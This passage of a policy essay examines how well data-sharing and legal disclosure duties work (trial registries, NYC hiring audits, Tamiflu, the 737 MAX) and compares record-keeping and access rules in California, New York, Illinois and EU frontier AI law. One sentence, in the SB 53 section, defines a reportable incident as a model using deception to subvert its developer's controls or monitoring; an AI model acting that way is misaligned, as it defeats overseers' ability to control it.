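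In 2016 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors proposed that researchers make trial data public within six months of publishing their results, but in 2017 it settled for requiring a statement about data sharing. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) covers 487 trials that *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published after that. Of these, 334 had statements that data would be shared. Only two of the data sets were publicly available on a journal website, though researchers may have placed others elsewhere.

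*Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compares trials from before and after data-sharing statements were required. The researchers obtained data for 2 of 65 trials (3.1%) from each period. The number of trials with a statement rose from none to 11, but in six of those the trial authors said that the data were not available.

This is weak evidence that statements have no effect at all, because only one of the ten journals had a policy that fully complied with the committee's requirement. The researchers also sized their sample to detect a rise from below 5% to above 25%, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

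### Why the moment of deposit matters

A journal editor can delay publication until authors supply their data, but most people who ask for data afterward have little to offer in return. Supplying data is also easier early on, when the files are in use and the people who made them are usually still on the project.

*Proceedings of the Royal Society B* uses this leverage openly. Authors must state where their data are on its submission form, which includes the warning "Your paper will be unsubmitted without this information." In *From policy to practice*, Ivimey-Cook, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2025) found that 96.5% of 2,000 research submissions with data came with a link or a supplementary file. They did not see the submissions that editors had sent back, so the figure reflects the journal's enforcement rather than what authors do unprompted.

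The researchers could see what authors first submitted to another journal, *Ecology Letters*. In 2021 authors could promise to supply a link after acceptance, and 34 of 201 submissions (17%) included one straight away, a count inferred from the researchers' test statistic. In late 2023, when the journal required a link at submission, 124 of 291 (43%) had one. Sharing was becoming more common anyway, which may explain part of the increase. More than half of the late 2023 submissions still lacked a working link, although a few of those papers may not have used any data.

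Authors are much less cooperative when the request to deposit comes years later. In *Expanding the data Ark*, Dulitzki, Crane and colleagues (2024) tried to collect the data from 160 highly cited social science articles in a public archive. The data for 14 were already available, so the researchers asked authors for the data from the other 146 and sent up to two reminders. Ninety-three authors did not reply, although every message went to an address that appeared to work. Another 21 refused, and three said they were locating or preparing the data but never delivered it.

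Of the remaining 29 authors, 15 said their data were already freely available, six pointed to systems with restricted access, and one shared data only with the team. Only seven, or 5% of those contacted, placed new data in the archive. Authors who refused mostly cited legal or ethical constraints (11) or said the data belonged to somebody else (10), while three said the data no longer existed or could not be found. Some of these obstacles would also have blocked public deposit at publication, but the authors could then have explained them in the article.

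Requests made soon after publication can work fairly well, so the advantage of deposit over a request should grow as a paper ages. In their comparison of 12 journals, Vines and colleagues also wrote to authors whose data were not online, about a year after publication, and received 34 of 57 data sets (59%) in an average of 7.7 days. Evolutionary biologists seem unusually willing to share, but 29% of the authors contacted never replied, and one had already lost the data. Some were upset when the researchers reminded them of the journal's policy.

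Once deposit places the files in an independent archive, the author can also no longer lose them, ignore a request or add conditions. Readers of a public archive do not have to explain who they are or what they are looking for, which helps anyone who wants to check results that the author would rather leave unexamined. Archiving need not be expensive. Vines and colleagues cite an estimate that the archive Dryad needs about $400,000 a year to maintain its collection and add 10,000 data sets, or $40 for each new one. This does not include the time authors spend preparing their files.

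When deposit is mandatory, the data still missing may be held mainly by the most reluctant authors. *The Dawn of Open Access to Phylogenetic Data* reports that papers in journals with a shared archiving mandate were more likely to have archived data, but that requests for data succeeded less often for those papers than for papers in other journals. One plausible explanation is that cooperative authors had already deposited their data, so the requests went mainly to those who had avoided the rule.

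Many journals still do not require deposit. Ivimey-Cook and colleagues found that 38% of 275 journals in ecology and evolution required data sharing, and some of those required it only after acceptance. *Journal Research Data Policies in Materials Science* (2026) reports that only 7% of journals in that field require authors to make all research data public in all cases. In the social and behavioural sciences, Miske and colleagues found that the share of 62 journals requiring data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in mid-2025.

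### Incomplete and unusable deposits

Authors who are required to deposit data can still deposit files that are incomplete or hard to reuse. In *Public Data Archiving in Ecology and Evolution*, Roche, Kruuk and colleagues (2015) examined 100 data sets from journals with strong archiving policies. They judged 56% to be incomplete and 64% to be archived in a way that partly or entirely prevented reuse. Typical problems were unexplained column headings, tables saved as PDF files, and averages in place of raw data. *Opening Pandora's Box* reports similar results for 71 open data sets in psychology, of which 51% were incomplete and 68% were hard to reuse.

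Many of these faults look accidental. Nearly 40% of the incomplete data sets in Roche and colleagues' sample were missing only a little data, and ecologists receive little training in data management. But the researchers warn that authors who fear competition can deliberately archive files that nobody else can use. Most journals would not notice, because they check only that a statement and a valid link exist.

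Better checks may help. After the new rule at *Cognition*, 38% of the data sets that authors reported as available were not reusable, but this share had fallen to about a quarter by the end of the study. *Assessing computational reproducibility in Behavior Research Methods* reports that, among articles published before that journal changed its policy, older ones had less complete and less reusable files. Age made almost no difference among articles published after the change, but most of these were less than four years old, so it is too early to say whether their files will last.

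Even good data files may not be enough to check a result. Hardwicke and colleagues tried to recalculate a set of published numbers from 35 articles with apparently reusable data, most of them published after *Cognition* introduced its rule. They succeeded without help for 11 articles. For the other 24, they asked the authors for explanations, which resolved the problems in 11 cases and left at least one number unexplained in 13. The most common problem was an incomplete description of the analysis in the article, which a rule about data alone would not have fixed.

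## How well legal disclosure duties work outside AI

The strongest objection to the scientific evidence is that scientists could be a poor guide to how AI developers will behave under a disclosure law. The scientists in these experiments faced no penalty for ignoring an email, whereas a company that withholds documents from a regulator may face a fine, a subpoena or the loss of a licence. Governments have imposed disclosure duties on drug companies, employers and aircraft makers, and the results show how much legal force increases disclosure.

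The objection assumes that a company concerned only with money will withhold a document if disclosing it would cost more than the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A $1 million fine with a 1% chance of payment has an expected cost of $10,000. Legislators set the fine, but the chance of paying it depends on whether the regulator notices that a document is missing, can show that the law required it, and decides to act.

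### Clinical trial results in the United States

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials (the companies, universities and other bodies responsible for them) to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completing the trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of violation, so a sponsor two years late could owe over $7 million.

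Results for the first trials under the law's detailed rules became due in January 2018. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials, excluding those whose sponsors had permission to delay. Sponsors had met the deadline for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and had submitted results, on time or late, for 2,686 (63.8%). The median time to submission was 424 days, only 59 days over the limit, but sponsors of 1,523 trials had submitted nothing. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

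Even 41% is far better than the 7% of biomedical authors who sent Gabelica the data they had promised, which supports the objection. But the comparison somewhat overstates how well the law works, because sponsors only have to post summary results, while Gabelica asked for raw data.

Companies also had about three times the odds of complying as universities and other sponsors outside the US government. Sponsors running large numbers of trials had nearly 12 times the odds of smaller ones. Fear of fines could explain part of this, but so could having staff to file results. Frontier developers can afford such staff, so overseers have some reason to expect more from them than from a university laboratory. But drug companies often filed late despite their large budgets. *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) cites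 a figure of 43.2% for full compliance among 3,951 industry trials.

Reporting seems to have improved since then. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the studies that very probably fall under the law and are past their deadline have no results on the website, compared with 36% in the 2019 count. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, gives an independent estimate of 21.5%. The three counts define a due trial differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The FDA cannot tell from the website alone exactly which trials the law covers. TranspariMED says FDA staff have to search each trial's files to find out, which makes enforcement slow.

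### The effect of an official letter

The FDA begins enforcement by privately sending the sponsor a pre-notice, a warning that it will check for the missing trial results after 30 days. If they are still missing, the FDA can issue a public notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can seek a fine.

The FDA has rarely gone beyond the first step. Between 2013 and April 2021 it sent 58 pre-notices, when almost 3,000 trials lacked results. By April 2026 it had sent a total of 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The agency's enforcement list on *ClinicalTrials.gov* shows no penalty for any of the eight. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more letters in October 2026, which apparently brings the number to ten. When the campaign group Universities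 Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned for fines, the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to impose penalties, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

No sponsor has paid a fine so far, yet most still report, often late. Some presumably report from a sense of duty, and others to protect their reputation or in case the FDA becomes stricter.

The letters seem to work very well. Ramachandran and colleagues obtained all 58 pre-notices through a freedom-of-information request. Fifty-seven concerned missing results, and by August 2021 more than 90% of the recipients had submitted them, in a median of about three weeks. All three sponsors who had received a formal notice by then reported within a month. *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, a later analysis by the petitioners, Universities Allied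 for Essential Medicines, also found that formal notices brought faster responses than pre-notices.

When a sponsor has missed a legal deadline and then files within weeks of a warning, the warning is the likely reason, although the FDA did not assign these letters at random and a few sponsors may have been about to report anyway. Vickers's reminder to four scientists, which carried no threat, had produced no data. The FDA's letters named a trial, a legal duty and a possible fine, and that was enough to get sponsors to report even though the agency had never collected a fine.

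On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 sponsors about more than 3,000 trials and asked them to comply voluntarily. It told the magazine *Undark*, in a statement that TranspariMED reproduces, that automated email let it avoid the case-by-case review that formal action requires. A mass email is a weaker threat than a letter about one trial, and it is too early to say how many results the FDA's email has produced.

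Regulators may also hesitate to act against their own government. By April 2021 the FDA had sent no pre-notices to federal agencies, although the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was responsible for many of the trials with unreported results. The NIH can withhold grants from researchers who fail to report results, but it had historically declined to do so.

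### Documents without results in Europe

Under the European Union's drug trial law, in force since 2022, sponsors must file a summary of results on a public registry within 12 months of a trial's end, along with a version for lay readers. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner describes a study he led of the first 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 116 on time and 20 late, and had published no substantive results for the other 98 (42%).

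Some sponsors had met the duty in form only, so an official who only counted uploads would have recorded them as compliant. Bruckner's team found 47 supposed results documents that omitted the number of participants, the data for at least one main outcome, or both. Some did not make clear whether the trial had recruited any patients. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds that some sponsors redacted the data or wrote that they were still analysing the results. Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, concludes that sponsors could upload almost any PDF because no regulator checked the contents.

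These trials are an early sample from a registry of more than 8,400, so sponsors may do better once they know the system. Regulators replied to health groups' complaints about missing results in the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). They promised more reminders, better monitoring and, by the end of 2026, public counts of trials with summaries. They also described the quality of the content as a shared responsibility of the member states, the European Commission and the agency, which means each can assume that another is checking the files.

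Evidence from individual countries suggests that regulators' attention matters more than the size of the fine. *Euro Roundup*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, covers seven European countries with a legal framework for reporting. Most of those with a maximum fine set it between €25,000 and €50,000, which is trivial for a large drug company, while Belgium allowed €250,000. Six of the seven were contacting late sponsors, and reporting improved.

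By May 2021, leading universities and other non-commercial sponsors had posted results for 55% of the trials whose results were due on the older European registry. The rate was 94% in the United Kingdom, 69% in Belgium and 58% in Germany. A parliamentary committee had publicly pressed British universities about their missing results, and they had a strong incentive to avoid further embarrassment. The countries differ in other ways too, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of that pressure.

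### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify job applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law has no equivalent of the registry that shows drug regulators when a trial ended.

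*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a study in which 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits and notices as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students examined 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each one's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case they had missed anything. They found audits from 18 employers (5%), notices from 13 (3%), and both from only 11.

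The researchers explain that the 95% figure is not a violation rate, because the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. One employer may therefore need an audit for software that another can use without one. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how its recruiters weigh a score.

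An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply to it, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it has chosen to hide. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". The rate of compliance with the duty to publish an audit could be anywhere from 4.6%, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that published one, and the students' search cannot narrow this range. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs.

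Evidence suggests that some employers hid bad results. Auditors compute an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so rates of 30% and 40% give a ratio of 0.75. Under federal practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, staff at audit firms said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test, and that several firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students began.

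Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor audit without breaking any city rule. But publishing it gives evidence to federal regulators and to applicants who want to sue. The maximum city penalty for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more, so a company's lawyer could reasonably advise it to withhold the audit and risk the fine. An AI developer whose test results would help a plaintiff could have the same reason to withhold them. A higher fine would help only if the regulator could find out that the results existed.

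In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies. The 17 cases are only "potential" for the reason the researchers identified, but the city could hardly have judged cases it had not noticed.

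The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised how the department handled complaints. In a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, he said the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor their audits. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the department has since agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

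A more objective definition would help, since an employer can easily dispute how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. The threshold of 10^26 training operations in US state laws on frontier AI is harder to dispute, although developers still count the operations themselves.

### Tamiflu

Incomplete files can mislead official reviewers for years. Before and during the 2009 influenza pandemic, governments stockpiled Roche's drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia. Much of the evidence came from a 2003 paper that pooled ten of Roche's trials, only two of which had appeared in journals.

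In 2009 the British and Australian governments asked researchers at Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, to update their assessment of the drug. Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that Cochrane's earlier conclusion about complications depended on the 2003 paper, and that the reviewers had never seen the data behind it. The reviewers asked the paper's authors for the data and were sent to Roche. The company offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would also have barred the reviewers from revealing that the agreement existed, and they declined.

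*The BMJ* made the dispute public in December 2009, and Roche promised to release full study reports within days. A clinical study report is a company's detailed account of a trial, including its methods, protocol and results, and is often thousands of pages long. Roche supplied the opening parts of the ten reports, about 3,200 pages in all. The researchers then requested the reports from the European Medicines Agency, which approves medicines for the European Union. They received more than 25,000 pages and learned that the agency did not have complete reports for some of the trials either, and had approved the drug without them.

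Roche delivered the full reports in 2013, nearly four years after promising them and after a long campaign by *The BMJ*. The reviewers had concluded in 2006 that the drug reduced complications of the lower airways, but they withdrew that conclusion in 2009 because they could not check it. In 2014, with full reports on 20 trials of oseltamivir (Tamiflu), they found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and caused nausea and vomiting. They found no clear reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence that it prevented pneumonia. Britain had by then spent £424 million on its stockpile of the drug.

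Other researchers disagreed with the new assessment. In 2015 a team funded by a foundation that had received a grant from Roche reanalysed individual patient data. Among people with laboratory-confirmed influenza, they found that those who took Tamiflu had fewer chest complications and hospital admissions. Complete documents therefore did not settle how well Tamiflu works, but they let both sides argue about the evidence itself, including which patients to count and how to define pneumonia. In 2009 nobody outside the company and its regulators could do that.

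### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, before it could sell the 737 MAX. The FAA could withhold that approval, a far greater penalty than a fine, but it still lacked crucial information about the aircraft's flight-control software.

The software, MCAS, automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS was originally designed to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when two kinds of reading were abnormal, and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS no longer needed the second kind of reading, so one faulty sensor could activate it.

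The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and its flight-test staff knew that Boeing had extended it to low speeds. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. Key FAA certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements told the inspector general that they had been unaware of the change. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked those training officials to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed, thinking that it would operate only in rare conditions. The chief technical pilot learned of the change in a simulator that November and did not correct their impression.

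Investigators for a House of Representatives committee also found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who knew of the test were also authorized to do certification work on the FAA's behalf.

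Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings triggered the flight-control system MCAS. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and victims' families. A jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud.

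An outdated safety analysis is a harder problem than a missing trial result. The FAA had a safety analysis of MCAS and no obvious reason to suspect that it described an older design. It could have used its power to demand an update only if someone had told the right officials about the change. The agency was partly at fault, because its flight-test staff knew about the change but its engineers and training officials did not. An AI developer could create the same problem by submitting a model report and then changing the model, its safeguards or the way staff use it, so that a report that was accurate when submitted no longer describes the current system.

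### Drug-approval dossiers

Companies share much more of their trial evidence when they want permission to sell a new drug. They send the regulator clinical study reports and, in the United States, usually data on individual patients. If the regulator finds a gap, it can stop the review until the company fills it. Every month of delay costs the company sales, so a slow reply hurts the company more than the regulator. Cochrane's researchers were in the opposite position, because their governments were already buying Tamiflu while they waited for the evidence.

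More detailed trial data can affect a regulator's judgement. The FDA, which typically examines trial data in more detail than its European counterpart, was more cautious about Tamiflu from early on. The drug's US label states that it has not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications of influenza.

In 2016 the European Medicines Agency also began publishing clinical study reports from applications. Because the agency already holds the files, outsiders get the same advantages as if companies had deposited them in an independent archive. Companies can propose redactions, but the agency decides which to accept. Publication still depends on the agency having enough staff. The agency suspended it for most medicines in 2018, when it had to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in 2023.

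Drug companies are slower to publish results when approval does not depend on publication. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024. On average, their results took more than a year, the legal limit, to become public. Some of these sponsors may have had permission to delay or been exempt from the rule, so the average does not show how many broke the law.

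A regulator also loses leverage once it has approved a product. The FDA lets companies finish some safety and effectiveness studies after approval, and *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many are behind schedule or overdue. RAPS's *Study* gives a more favourable picture of 88 post-approval trials that companies had agreed or been ordered to carry out. They had completed 76 by the end of 2023 and published 67 of those. They published results for 94% of the completed effectiveness trials but only 75% of the completed safety trials.

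### How far the objection survives

The objection is right that a company with a legal department will usually answer a regulator who names a missing document and the rule that requires it. The FDA's letters suggest that a credible threat can get a response without a fine. Overseers should therefore expect a much better response from AI developers than Gabelica got from scientists, at least when the overseers know what to ask for.

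The threat of a fine is much weaker where the regulator does not know that a document exists or that the law covers it. Even with larger fines, New York's officials would not have known which employers had unpublished audits, and the FAA's engineers would not have known that MCAS had changed. Larger fines might even give companies more reason to argue that a rule does not apply, or to avoid writing down results they would have to disclose. Regulators can reduce these problems by requiring companies to state why they consider themselves exempt, to report changes, and to submit documents before they get something they want, though agency staff then have to read those documents.

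## What AI laws require developers to keep, file and hand over

American states have adopted some of these remedies for AI. New York and Illinois will require the largest developers to register before operating a frontier model in the state. Like California, they also require a new report whenever a developer releases a substantially modified model. Their officials will therefore know which companies to ask and should have a fairly current description of each public model. But none of the three states gives its officials an explicit right to read what a developer has cut from its documents. The European Union gives its regulator that right and the power to request any other information it needs to check compliance.

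The state laws use the same two thresholds. They define a frontier developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

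The table compares the four sets of rules. The New York column describes the final RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework and model reports | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Summaries of framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
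| Filed automatically | Summaries of internal-use risk and incident reports, to the Office of Emergency Services | Same, plus registration, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same, plus registration and redacted audit report, to the state emergency agency; some also to the Attorney General | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports, to the AI Office |
| Handed over on request | No explicit right | No explicit right | Redacted audit report | Technical documentation, other information needed to check compliance, access to the model |
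| Kept | Redacted text for five years, with no starting date | Same | Same; full audit report for deployment plus five years | Ten years after the model reaches the market |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same | Same | In filed copies, only what national security law requires |
| Public-records requests | Internal-use summaries and incident reports exempt | Same | Same; full audit report also exempt | Officials must protect confidential information |
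| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What California publishes and what it receives

A large developer in California must write, publish and follow a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

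The developer decides what the framework promises. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer could set weak thresholds and still comply, as long as it described them and followed them.

Developers must also publish a model report, which SB 53 calls a transparency report, by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. They don't have to publish the assessments themselves.

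This duty applies only when a developer makes a model available to others, and not if it does so mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A purely internal system such as Anthropic's Model 2 would therefore not need a model report.

Under SB 53, California learns about internal models from the quarterly summaries of risk assessments that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, without needing its agreement. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill required developers to publish information from these assessments, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries to address opponents' concerns. The developer decides what goes into the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no explicit right to see the full assessment.

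Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident to the OES within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

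The internal-use summaries, like the incident reports, are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual account of incidents that contains only anonymised and combined information.

California could stop receiving some incident reports. The OES may accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, even if developers following the federal rule send nothing to California. New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send its new office a copy of each federal report when they file it.

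### Whether California can demand the redacted text

Developers must keep the text they redact for five years, but no provision of SB 53 lets the Attorney General, the OES or any other authority demand it, so the state has to rely on its general investigative powers. Under sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code, the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, can subpoena documents on matters within their jurisdiction and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. They generally do not have to prove a violation first. This power is substantial, but a developer can challenge the scope of a subpoena and delay its response.

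Without a right of access, the state also has difficulty enforcing the limits on redaction. A developer breaks the law if it cuts something without a permitted reason, but the state can seldom prove this without reading the missing passage. The published explanation may not help much, because the developer writes it and can keep it vague if more detail would reveal the secret.

SB 53's penalty clause also does not mention developers that fail to keep the text they redact. It allows fines for large developers that fail to publish or file a required document, make a materially false or misleading statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. The Attorney General could argue that a redacted document complies with the law only if the developer keeps the redacted passages, but a court might disagree. The penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same omission.

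An employee's tip could let the Attorney General subpoena a particular document instead of guessing which ones exist. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill. Illinois has similar protections for employees, but New York's RAISE Act has none.

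### When five years begin and end

SB 53 does not specify when its five years begin. Suppose that a developer publishes a redacted model report in January 2026 and withdraws the model in January 2030. It could delete the missing text at very different times under different rules:

- Five years from publication end in January 2031, one year after the withdrawal.
- Deployment plus five years ends in January 2035.
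- Ten years from the model's arrival on the market, the EU's period, end in January 2036 if the model and the report came out together.

The five years most naturally start at publication, but a developer could argue that they start when it writes the passage, which would let it delete the text even sooner. A fixed period works less well the longer a model stays in use. If the developer in this example kept its model on the market until 2032, it could delete the redacted text a year before withdrawing the model. An investigator looking into an accident in the model's last year would then have only the published version.

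SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only passages that developers cut from published documents. The law does not require them to keep test logs, full results or the internal assessments behind their quarterly summaries. Overseers can obtain such records by subpoena only if the developer still has them.

### One access clause in four texts

A year before it passed SB 53, California's legislature approved a right of access in SB 1047, a broader bill on the safety of frontier models. The bill would have required each developer to write a safety and security protocol, the equivalent of a safety framework, and publish it with redactions. According to the final text in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), the developer would also have had to give the Attorney General, on request, the unredacted protocol and the full report of an annual independent audit. Both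 documents would have been exempt from public-records requests once the Attorney General had them.

SB 1047 also had stricter rules on records. It required developers to keep the full protocol and audit reports for as long as the model was available, plus five years. They also had to keep records of their tests and results for the same period, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure. Each year, a chief technology officer or more senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance and describe the material they had reviewed.

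Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). His veto message objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings, so the veto is weak evidence that he opposed the access clause. But SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, had no such clause.

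New York's legislature passed a similar clause in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, which appears in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required developers to give the Attorney General and the state's emergency services division access to their protocols "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". Developers could withhold trade secrets from the public, but could withhold them from these officials only if federal law required it.

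The December version also copied SB 1047's retention period and its rule on test records. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The fines applied to breaches of any duty in the act's main section, so a developer that destroyed its records or refused access could have faced one.

Hochul had signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, while the sponsors wanted stronger safeguards. The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendment reached the legislature on 6 January 2026 and that Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so New York officials apparently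 had the right of access for about a week.

| Text | Official access to the unredacted protocol or framework | Retention of the full text | Repeatable test records | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | On request | Availability plus five years | Required | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations causing or threatening harm |
| SB 53, September 2025 | No explicit right | Redacted passages for five years | Not required | $1 million |
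| RAISE, signed December 2025 | On request | Deployment plus five years | Required | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE, amended March 2026 | No explicit right | Redacted passages for five years | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |

The lost rule on test records, which appeared in both SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, required developers to make and keep the records but gave officials no explicit right to see them. Officials had an explicit right only to the protocol and, under SB 1047, the audit report. To get the test records, they would still have needed a subpoena or another general power. The rule's main benefit was that detailed records would have existed to subpoena.

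### What remains of the RAISE Act

The amendment replaced the act's entire operative text. The version on the New York State Senate's website has no right of access on request, no retention period linked to deployment and no duty to record tests so that others can repeat them. Its redaction clause is nearly identical to California's and has the same five-year period without a starting date. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact". That is a fair description of what developers must publish, but the state lost its main way to obtain the information they leave out.

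New York's law kept some advantages over California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. They must also send quarterly summaries of risk from internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and can change the schedule only if the office agrees. A large developer must register with the office, identify its main owners and name three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for answering official inquiries. The office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to register, and developers pay the office's running costs.

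The office can also make rules. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. The act gives the example of requiring developers to file their safety frameworks with the office. Because the act allows redactions only in documents that developers publish, the office could plausibly demand the unredacted frameworks, which would restore much of what the amendment removed.

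A rule requiring detailed test records would be legally riskier. The act lets the office add requirements on reporting and publication, and a developer could argue that this power does not cover how it records its tests. Confidentiality could also be a problem if developers had to file the full text of their frameworks. The act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests but does not mention frameworks, so developers would depend on the state's general exemption for trade secrets.

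### Illinois and its auditors

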